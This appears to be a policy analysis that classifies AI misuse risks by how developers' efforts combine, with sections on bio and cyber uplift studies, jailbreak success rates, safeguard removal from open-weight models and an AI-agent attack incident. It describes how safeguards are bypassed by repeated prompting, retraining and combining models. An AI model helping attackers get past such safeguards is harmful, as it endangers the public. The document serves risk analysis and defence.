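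The β's are weights that let one actor's effort count for more than another's. The number ρ determines how well high efforts make up for low ones. When all the weights equal 1, ρ = 1 gives the sum of the efforts. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the lowest effort, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest.

The table applies step 4 to three invented actors whose efforts are 1, 4 and 9. Each has a weight of one third, so the total-effort row shows the average.

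| ρ | Rule | Protection now | Top doubles to 18 | Bottom stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | Weakest link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1 | Weaker link | 2.20 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Weaker link, milder | 4.00 | 5.83 | 2.78 |
| 1 | Total effort | 4.67 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| 2 | Better shot | 5.72 | 10.66 | 5.69 |
| → ∞ | Best shot | 9.00 | 18.00 | 9.00 |

In the total-effort row, each unit of effort adds a third of a unit of protection at both the top and the bottom. When ρ is 0.5, a unit of effort adds 0.20 at the top and 1.22 at the bottom. When ρ is 2, it adds 0.55 at the top and 0.03 at the bottom.

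When one actor stops completely, protection falls to zero in both of the first two rows, so a weaker-link risk can look like a strict minimum. Changing the middle actor's level is a better way to tell them apart. If it doubles from 4 to 8, protection stays at 1.00 under the strict minimum but rises from 2.20 to 2.43 in the second row. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), which tested systems built from several AI agents, concludes that their safety "largely tracks the minimum" of the models in them. Because of the word "largely", that finding could also fit a weaker-link rule.

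Nobody is likely to measure ρ for an AI risk with any precision, but knowing whether it is above or below 1 is usually enough to decide where the next unit of effort should go.

### When any single failure is enough

Some risks look like weakest link because one failure causes the whole disaster, yet the danger grows with every careless actor. These follow the *independent-chances rule*. If actor i has a chance qᵢ of causing the harm, and the chances are separate, the chance that everyone avoids it is

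P = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

Kunreuther and Heal apply this reasoning to computer networks where one infected machine can infect all the others. Suppose one computer is protected, the other n − 1 are not, and each unprotected computer has a chance q of passing an infection to it. The protected computer is then harmed with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(n−1), which approaches 1 as the network grows.

The product resembles a minimum in two ways. If one actor is almost sure to fail, P is close to zero whatever the others do. And raising one actor's chance of avoiding the harm by a given amount helps most when that actor is the least safe. But unlike with a minimum, improvements by the safer actors also help, and the number of actors matters. If a thousand actors each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that they all avoid it is only 37 per cent.

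Imagining another actor exactly as careless as the worst also helps distinguish weakest-link risks from independent chances. Under a strict weakest-link rule, overall safety equals the minimum across actors, so it doesn't change. With independent chances, overall safety is the product of each actor's chance of avoiding an incident, so it falls. An official who mistakes independent chances for a weakest-link risk will focus on the single worst firm and ignore hundreds of mediocre ones, and incidents will continue after the worst firm has reformed.

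When all the chances are small, the probability of harm is close to their sum, q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ, and the rule behaves much like total effort. The product is also related to the constant-elasticity formula. With weights of 1/n, that formula approaches the nth root of the product of the efforts as ρ approaches 0, which places the rule on the weaker-link side of total effort.

Two conditions need checking: the deployers' failures must be independent, and the harm from any one failure must reach everybody. If all the deployers rely on one model with one hidden fault, they will tend to fail together, and multiplying their separate probabilities will overstate the chance that at least one of them fails. The second condition doesn't hold for airlines that transfer luggage to one another without screening it, which Kunreuther and Heal contrast with computer networks. A bomb in a bag destroys only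 one aircraft, so in a large group of airlines the chance that a careful airline suffers from the others' carelessness never exceeds about 63 per cent, even if every dangerous bag changes airlines.

### Risks that pass through stages

A harm often has to get past prevention, timely detection and repair, and these stages may follow different rules. Suppose many firms deploy a model with a hidden flaw. Any of them may trigger it, so prevention follows the rule of independent chances. Detection is best shot if one observer can notice the flaw and warn everyone. Writing a fix is also best shot, because only one good fix is needed, but each firm then has to install it. If incidents continue after a good fix exists, the analyst has probably treated writing the fix and installing it as a single stage.

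Stages also combine with one another. Suppose prevention works 50 per cent of the time, detection 80 per cent and repair 70 per cent, each independently of the others. Harm occurs if prevention fails and detection and repair do not both succeed:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 22 per cent

Perfect detection would reduce this only to 15 per cent, because repair would still fail three times in ten.

Attacks have stages too. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) examines an attack by AI agents in July 2026, known as the Hugging Face incident after the platform for sharing AI models. A handful of coordinators and the agents they directed made the discoveries that drove the attack, and about 700 other agents joined in using those discoveries. Discovery was roughly a best-shot task for the attackers, because they could all use a single success. To prevent discovery, defenders therefore have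 to avoid even one lapse. Stopping the followers is probably closer to a total-effort task, because each one stopped makes the attack a little smaller.

The rule can change as protection improves. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers exchanging messages. At first, an attacker targets the less secure computer, so the weakest-link rule applies. Once both are secure enough, the attacker may turn to the routes between them. He must then block every route, so the best-shot rule applies.

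### Common misclassifications

A weakest-target risk can be mistaken for a weakest-link one. In the weakest-target game that Grossklags and colleagues analyse, the attacker harms only the least protected player, as a spammer might who needs a few easily captured computers. Each player therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the worst one, whereas under weakest link nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort. In the simplest version of the game, no set of fixed choices is stable, because some player can always gain by becoming slightly better protected than another. Two signs that a risk has been wrongly classed as weakest link are that the least careful actor is harmed while its neighbours are not, and that firms make a point of advertising how secure they are.

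A mixture of careful and careless firms is also poor evidence that one firm's care can substitute for another's. Kunreuther and Heal find that identical airlines in equilibrium either all screen their luggage or all leave it unscreened, because each airline's precautions make the others' more worthwhile. Identical people deciding whether to have a flu vaccination split into two groups, because each person's vaccination makes the next one less necessary. But firms with different costs can also produce a mixture under the airline model. Arce and Sandler describe a weaker-link good whose benefits tail off quickly. Leaving aside random choices, its only equilibria have one actor contributing a unit and the other nothing. An official who treats free-riding as evidence against a weaker link may therefore leave the work to the most willing actor when the next unit would do more good coming from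 the one contributing least.

Another mistake is to choose the scale of the response before classifying the risk. Blomquist and colleagues warn that an international agreement is wasted effort when single organisations could put the safeguard in place themselves, and that work on individual firms is wasted when the safeguard needs countries to coordinate. In the first case, firms that adopt the safeguard are safe long before the negotiations end. In the second, harm from abroad still reaches firms that meet every requirement.

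## Classifying misuse: help with biological and cyber attacks

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a serious attack, such as releasing a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers, needs only one model to agree. If four models refuse and a fifth helps, the refusals delay the attacker by a few minutes.

Applying the five steps shows that misuse is close to a weakest-link risk among models above the capability threshold for a given attack. The harm is an attack that would have failed without a model's help, so only the developers of those models count. One model's refusal cannot make up for another's compliance, and the person seeking help, unlike a virus, chooses where to ask.

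Some deployers belong on the list too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company offers in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company recently expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos. A vetted laboratory that is careless with its account could undo much of what Fable's extra safeguards achieve.

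### Five models and one seeker

Suppose five models are above the threshold, and each independently blocks 99 per cent of attempts to get dangerous help. If a seeker tries each model once, all five block him 0.99⁵ = 95 per cent of the time. If one developer is careless and its model blocks only 20 per cent of attempts, that figure drops to 0.99⁴ × 0.20 = 19 per cent. If the other four developers then improve to 99.9 per cent, which removes nine-tenths of their failures, it rises to 19.9 per cent.

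The table gives the chance that each of three kinds of seeker gets no help. The last three rows each take the second row as their starting point.

| Five models | Asks one at random | Asks the most lenient | Asks all five once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All block 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| One blocks only 20% | 83% | 20% | 19% |
| The other four improve to 99.9% | 84% | 20% | 20% |
| The lenient one improves to 50% | 89% | 50% | 48% |
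| A second one falls to 20% | 67% | 20% | 4% |

The columns show total effort, weakest link and independent chances, in that order. Misuse is a weakest-link risk only when the seeker knows which model is the most lenient and asks it once. But when one model is much worse than the rest, the last two columns nearly agree, and both are reasons to work on that model. They differ more when a second developer becomes careless, because the minimum stays at 20 per cent while a seeker who tries every model now fails only 4 per cent of the time.

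The column that applies depends on the person. Someone acting on impulse probably asks whatever model is already on his phone, while someone planning a mass killing has good reason to try every model.

A seeker can also try each model more than once. *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers can get past models' safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. That figure is for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model specially designed inputs, and safeguards built for biology may do better. Still, if the attempts were independent, it would imply a blocking rate of about 93 per cent per attempt. Even at 99 per cent, a seeker who made ten attempts on each of five models would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A developer that notices the attempts and closes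 the account can prevent most of this, so monitoring users matters as well as refusing requests.

On the other hand, if the same trick works on all five careful models, the 95 per cent in the first row should be closer to 99. The correction makes little difference if one model blocks only 20 per cent.

### A leader alone above the threshold

If only the leader's model is above the threshold, and it blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, everyone gets that level of protection whatever the other four models do. The leader can also withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Mythos Preview. But once a second model that blocks 20 per cent crosses the threshold, the chance of stopping someone who tries both falls to just under 20 per cent.

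Such a lead may be short, since even open-weight models lag the best closed ones by less than a year. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws but substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that that model equalled or beat the newer Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. A list of models above the threshold for writing attacks would have been out of date within two months, although the missing model came from the same company as the others, not from a careless rival.

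Whether a developer is alone also depends on the attack. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

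More than one developer is at the first threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it has said of similar models that it is hard to be fully confident either way.

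Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, and in November it concluded the same about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a test where teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that such tests will give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

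If these verdicts are right, the first developer to reach CB-2 may be the only one there for a time. But a model can help an attacker before it reaches CB-2. Anthropic's June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, places Mythos 5 below CB-2, although it says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such a model can contribute materially to an attack, so its safeguards matter even below CB-2.

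The threshold for CB-2 has also changed. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic moved it from significantly helping attackers to the harder task of replacing world-leading specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, adds that the verdict on Mythos 5.1 is based mostly on how the model performed with human testers, and much less on automated tests. An official drawing up the list of developers should therefore ask whether a model would help an attacker, since a model classed as "not CB-2" might still do so.

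### What the uplift studies found

*Uplift* is the extra chance of success that access to a model gives someone attempting a harmful task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

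The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits these results better than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for those models and those users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

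Biology tasks done on a computer gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

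About 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. Much of that information has innocent uses, and a developer might reasonably choose not to block it. Even so, a blocking rate of 99 per cent looks optimistic for models of that generation.

Earlier trials were mostly small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts and a 2025 laboratory test with eight people found no significant uplift. Another trial measured an uplift of 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two 2026 studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

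If that is right, uplift should be high for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory work, but the direct evidence is more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice through capture-the-flag contests, which are practice hacking competitions, and found that an AI agent made it easier to get started. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which used data from a larger competition, still describes it as unclear how much models improve people's performance.

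Evidence from actual attacks partly fills the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites AI companies' own reports of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. According to ABC11's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), by September 2026 lone individuals could mount attacks that would have been impossible a year before. Such reports show that attackers use models, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much less the attackers would have managed without AI.

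### Does low uplift make the question moot?

If no model gave any uplift, none would be above the threshold, and there would be nothing to classify. The laboratory trial does not rule out all uplift, but its result is relevant to how much a careless developer matters.

Suppose a seeker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack without a model, and keeps that chance if every model blocks him. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, his chance is 1.02 in 1,000 when all five developers are careful and 1.32 in 1,000 when one is careless. If a model makes success ten times as likely, the figures are 1.4 and 8.3 in 1,000. The rule is the same in both cases, but the careless developer adds more than twenty times as much risk in the second. With an uplift of 1.4, an official could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere.

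So the classification is moot only while uplift stays low, and there is reason to think it will rise. The strongest explanation for the weak laboratory result is that bench work requires manual skill, which text cannot supply. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks combining biology and software. In one test, a model wrote and ran the instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. Such robots are not widely available, but they reduce the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against reading their result as a worst case, because newer models make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

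Another problem is that the trial ended in August 2025 but its results did not appear until February 2026. A developer that waited for proof of uplift before building safeguards would get it after releasing a more capable model, and by then a less careful rival might have released one too.

### Materials, skill and policing

Even with a model's help, an attacker must still obtain materials, do the practical work and avoid arrest. Misuse therefore passes through stages, each with its own rule.

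Suppose that of the seekers who get help from a model, a fifth can obtain what they need, a tenth of those have the skill to use it, and the police miss half of those. One in a hundred of those who get help then succeeds. With five careful developers, 4.9 per cent of seekers get help and 0.05 per cent succeed, but with one careless developer these figures rise to 81 per cent and 0.81 per cent. The later barriers cut the number of successful attacks a hundredfold, but one careless developer still multiplies it by about sixteen.

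Materials probably also follow the weakest-link rule, because a buyer can look for the supplier that asks the fewest questions. Skill is different because it comes from the attacker rather than from any group of defenders, and it seems to be a real barrier for now. When experts tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

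Detection favors the defenders much more, because one good tip to the police may be enough. If five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a seeker who tries all their models, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. If one developer stops looking, that chance falls only to 34 per cent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Blocking them closes one source of help, and telling the authorities could also protect against whatever model they try next. But the careful developers never notice a seeker who goes straight to the careless one.

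The multiplication above also treats the barriers as separate, but a capable model may lower several at once. For instance, Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone evade gene-synthesis companies' checks on orders. Mythos 5.1 did not do so reliably, and the company doubts that the test predicts real-world success well. If later models do better, a careless developer will weaken the second barrier as well as the first.

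Cyberattacks have fewer such barriers, since the attacker needs no materials or laboratory skills, but potential victims can do more to protect themselves. A firm that keeps its systems up to date and its backups offline gains some protection whatever AI developers do, like the landowner with his own dyke. For cyberattacks, the weakest-link label therefore fits the supply of help from models but fits the resulting damage less well.

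### Safe models in combination

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe on its own.

A simple minimum handles combinations of models poorly because it scores each model separately and takes the lowest score. If attackers can get more help by combining models, that score is only an upper limit on protection, and the true level may be lower. Five developers could each pass a test honestly, yet their models could still help with an attack when used together. Raising the lowest score would still help, but someone would also have to test the models together, and test them again whenever a new one came out.

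### Paying for safeguards when a rival has none

Safeguards cost a developer money and can annoy its customers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some topics to a weaker model. The company admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Two months later, it cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A rival without safeguards avoids both problems and may pick up the annoyed customers.

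How much protection a developer gains by spending on safeguards depends on the other developers. Suppose a developer can block either 20 or 99 per cent of attempts, and a seeker tries all five models. If the other four block 99 per cent, the better safeguards raise protection from 19 to 95 per cent. If one of those four blocks only 20 per cent, they raise it from 4 to 19 per cent. If one of the four blocks nothing, protection is zero either way, and a developer that cared only about preventing the attack would spend nothing, however much it stood to lose.

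Developers have other reasons to improve their safeguards. Some casual seekers pick a model at random, and against them the same improvement adds 16 percentage points of protection whatever rival developers do. A developer may also want safeguards ready because it expects to be the only one above the next threshold, where they will have their full effect.

Blame is probably the strongest reason for a developer to maintain safeguards. If courts and customers blame the company whose model helped with an attack, each developer wants to be safer than its least safe rival, as in the weakest-target game. That can keep a company's safeguards well above zero. But determined attackers then go to the rival, so the safeguards protect the company while doing very little for the public.

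A lenient rival can also change how a developer judges its own release. Before launching its model Beam, the AI company Reflection compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, a model already available, helped novices plan a biological weapon on paper. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam helped less, though the trial was small and involved no laboratory work. The comparison is the right one if people seeking such help always go to the most helpful model, because a less helpful new model then adds no danger. If they try several models, the comparison understates the danger. In the illustration, adding a sixth model that blocks only 20 per cent would cut the protection from 19 to 4 per cent, even though it was no worse than one of the existing five.

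The four careful developers in the illustration can add less than one percentage point by perfecting their own safeguards, but they would add 76 points by getting the fifth developer to match their current safeguards.

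## Classifying open-weight models and the removal of their safeguards

Suppose the fifth developer has already published its model's weights. Even if it then agreed to match the other four developers' safeguards, the 76 points would still be out of reach, because anyone who has downloaded the old model can keep using it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

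A company that runs its own model can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, because every request passes through its computers. Someone who downloads a model can run it privately, switch off any filter that came with it, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute concludes in a July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that releasing a model with dangerous abilities for download creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

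The releaser's last chance to act is therefore before publication. It can retrain its own model to be harmful and test what the altered version can do. It can also offer the model to a limited group first and watch how they use it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of a deliberately altered model, and none mentioned a staged release. Some developers may have taken these steps without reporting them.

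"Open-weight risk" is too broad to classify because it covers three groups whose efforts combine differently. *Releasers* publish weights, *modifiers* remove the safeguards, and researchers look for safeguards that modifiers cannot remove.

### Releasers: a minimum that can only fall

Among open-weight models capable enough to enable a given harm, the one with the weakest lasting safeguards determines how well everyone is protected from it.

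Suppose three developers release open-weight models above the threshold. The first, in January, scores 8 out of 10 for safeguards that survive alteration. The second, in June, scores 2, and the third, in December, scores 9. Protection is 8, then 2, and then still 2. Since nobody can withdraw the June model, the minimum covers every release up to the present:

X(t) = the lowest xᵢ among all models released by time t

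This number can fall but never rise. An official who persuades the June developer to reform therefore gains nothing at this level of capability. The reform helps at the next level, which no open-weight model has reached yet, so officials need to persuade a careless developer before it releases a model at that level.

Until the first such release, the number of developers who could make one also matters. If six developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a poorly protected model within a year, the chance that none does is 53 per cent. With twelve developers, it is 28 per cent. An analyst looking ahead should therefore use the independent-chances rule and switch to the minimum once releases have happened.

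An open-weight model should be scored on how often it refuses dangerous requests after someone has altered it. Scoring it only on its refusals at release is a common mistake. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites an earlier survey which found that altered models comply with about 74 per cent of unsafe requests. Once altered, a model that refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests at release may therefore be close to the careless developer's model in the last section, which blocked 20 per cent.

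Some models need little alteration. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. But AISI, which sells no models, found similar results with two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

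### Modifiers: one altered copy serves everyone

Removing a model's safeguards is close to a best-shot task, because once one person has done it well and posted the result, nobody else needs the skill. Defenders therefore face a weakest-link problem, in which they would have to stop everyone capable of removing the safeguards.

The analyst also doesn't need to list each downloader as an actor who counts. If any one of them disappeared, another would alter the model, so no single downloader's restraint makes anyone safer. The analyst can treat the alteration as a given and return to the releaser's decision.

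10a Labs, a security research company, searched a large AI model-sharing platform, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, and found 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed safeguards. These came from at least 1,055 accounts, 61 per cent of which had published only one. Other accounts compressed and repackaged the models to run on ordinary computers, producing another 8,164 copies.

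Even if one altered copy is enough, there are thousands, because developers keep releasing new models and people have to alter each one separately. People also want different sizes and formats. "Better shot" may therefore be a more accurate description than a strict best shot, since a second altered model still adds something.

A larger supply of altered models doesn't seem to add much. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use altered models, and a single family of models powers 30 per cent of them. In November 2025 a new program made it much easier to remove safeguards, and the output of altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the number of new applications had already begun to climb in mid-2025, when altered models became easier to install, so a shortage of models was evidently not what had held developers back.

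10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. People could use the other 75 per cent for good or bad purposes. An AI model sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so the 25 per cent is a rough figure.

The survey also provides little evidence about the gravest harms. About 41 per cent of the altered models and their copies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and many of these are probably not capable enough to help with serious attacks. The survey is better evidence of how readily people remove safeguards than of how much damage they do afterwards.

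### Does concentration offer a point of control?

More than a thousand accounts alter models, but just three accounts produced 52 per cent of the 8,164 repackaged copies. One of the three describes itself as part of another's team, so there may be only two groups. 10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, and suggests that changes there would affect more of what people can get than action against the accounts that first altered the models.

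One of the three accounts, which had 936 copies, disappeared from the platform after 10a Labs had collected its data. According to 10a Labs, the account's models still exist in copies that others had made.

The three accounts posted 52 per cent of the repackaged copies, but a determined user needs only one copy. Removing everything those accounts posted would leave almost 4,000 repackaged copies, as well as the originals. Suppose the platform also deleted the originals, and each altered model had two repackaged copies, each with an independent 52 per cent chance of being on one of the three accounts. Both copies of a given model would then be removed 27 per cent of the time. The chance of removing all copies of ten such models would be about two in a million. This calculation excludes copies that people might upload from their own disks.

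Removing altered models does more against people who take whatever is easiest to find. The documentation of 43 per cent of the applications refers to a single registry, from which a user can install a model with one command. Only 14 per cent refers to direct downloads from the sharing platform. If that registry stopped offering altered models, many casual users would probably not look elsewhere. Protection against these users depends roughly on how many copies remain easy to find, which is the total-effort rule.

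Takedowns also harm innocent users, because the same accounts repackage ordinary models. One of the three has posted more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them altered. An official might still think it worthwhile to make altered models harder to get, but should not expect this to stop a planned attack. The number of takedowns is the wrong measure of success if a capable altered model remains easy to find.

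### Researchers: safeguards that survive alteration

Research on tamper resistance, which means making safeguards hard to remove, is a best-shot problem. If one group publishes a method that works, every developer who releases open-weight models can use it.

Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse requests without removing its knowledge, so someone modifying the model only has to undo the refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered version. The filter flagged the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In one variant of the filter, a small AI classifier then restored some of the harmless documents. Filtering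 used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge. On the harder form of a biology test, where they could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. To imitate someone modifying the models, the researchers then retrained them on about 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of the missing kind of material. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few dozen.

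Filtering also kept working after harmless retraining. Businesses often retrain a model on their own documents, which can accidentally remove safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge, while a rival defence added after training quickly stopped working.

Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing information. A filtered model answered questions well when given a relevant passage. Adding the rival defence helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text could also read it themselves, so a model may add little in such cases. This is less reassuring if the difficulty lies in understanding the facts rather than finding them. The test also used factual recall as a stand-in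 for dangerous ability, and the models were far smaller than frontier models.

The August 2026 review of open problems by Casper and colleagues shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, but its conclusions about filtering are more cautious. More studies have since found that filtering can keep a model from learning a whole field of science. But it does not seem to work for some narrow topics or for general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little detail for anyone to tell why. Nobody yet knows whether filtering can remove a model's ability to attack computers without also removing its ability to defend them.

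The review reports little progress on safeguards added after training. Independent testers can still undo the best of them within several hundred steps of retraining. Casper and colleagues also doubt that counting steps is the right way to judge a safeguard, since even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable text for the retraining may be harder than paying for the computing.

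As in other best-shot problems, somebody has to volunteer to do this research. Casper and colleagues say that private firms have limited incentives to do it. As with other safeguards, a rival's unprotected model can make a firm's spending pointless. *Deep Ignorance* came from a non-profit laboratory, a government institute and a university, none of which sells a frontier model. The three organizations published their code, data and models for others to use.

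Publishing a method does not ensure that releasers will adopt it. Of the ten model families in the review, six came with at least a brief mention of selecting training data for safety, and none with any mention of training to resist tampering. Although discovering a method is a best-shot problem, adoption is a weakest-link problem, because if nine releasers at a given level of capability filter their data and the tenth does not, seekers will use the tenth one's model.

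### How far behind open models are

If open-weight models will eventually match a closed lab's models, the value of the lab's safeguards depends on how long that takes.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the world's best models in overall capability. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. Four months is the average gap between the two dates. The test is generous, because an open-weight model passes if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of resamplings of the data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher actual score, the gap grew to six months.

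The real gap may be wider than the measured one. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed labs also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't test and score them.

For cyberattacks, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a similar index restricted to cyber skills. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, scored as well as the top closed models had six to seven months earlier (see also Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

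AISI estimated the gap of four to seven months from its own tests. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on these as closed models released that February. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

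Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and different models, so Epoch AI's October figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again since July. AISI measures the time from one release date to another, whereas a gap measured to "today" grows every day until the next open-weight release.

Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag can be short and the gap large because closed models had improved unusually fast in April 2026. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would improve by the same amount.

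No comparable estimate exists for biology, and AISI says its cyber results do not carry over to other abilities, so officials should not assume that a six-month lead in one field means the same lead in another.

### What a few months buy

A closed lab's safeguards buy time, and the value of that time depends on what defenders do with it.

Suppose a new AI capability would lead to ten successful cyberattacks a month if anyone could use it and nobody had prepared. Defenders who know about it can fix a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, which reduces the attacks proportionally. At first, only one closed lab has the capability, and its safeguards prevent all misuse. Later, an open-weight model gains the same capability, with safeguards that prevent no misuse. The table shows the number of attacks over the first two years.

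| Closed lab's lead | Attacks if defenders prepare | Attacks if nobody prepares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 240 |
| 4 months | 58 | 200 |
| 7 months | 40 | 170 |
| 10 months | 27 | 140 |

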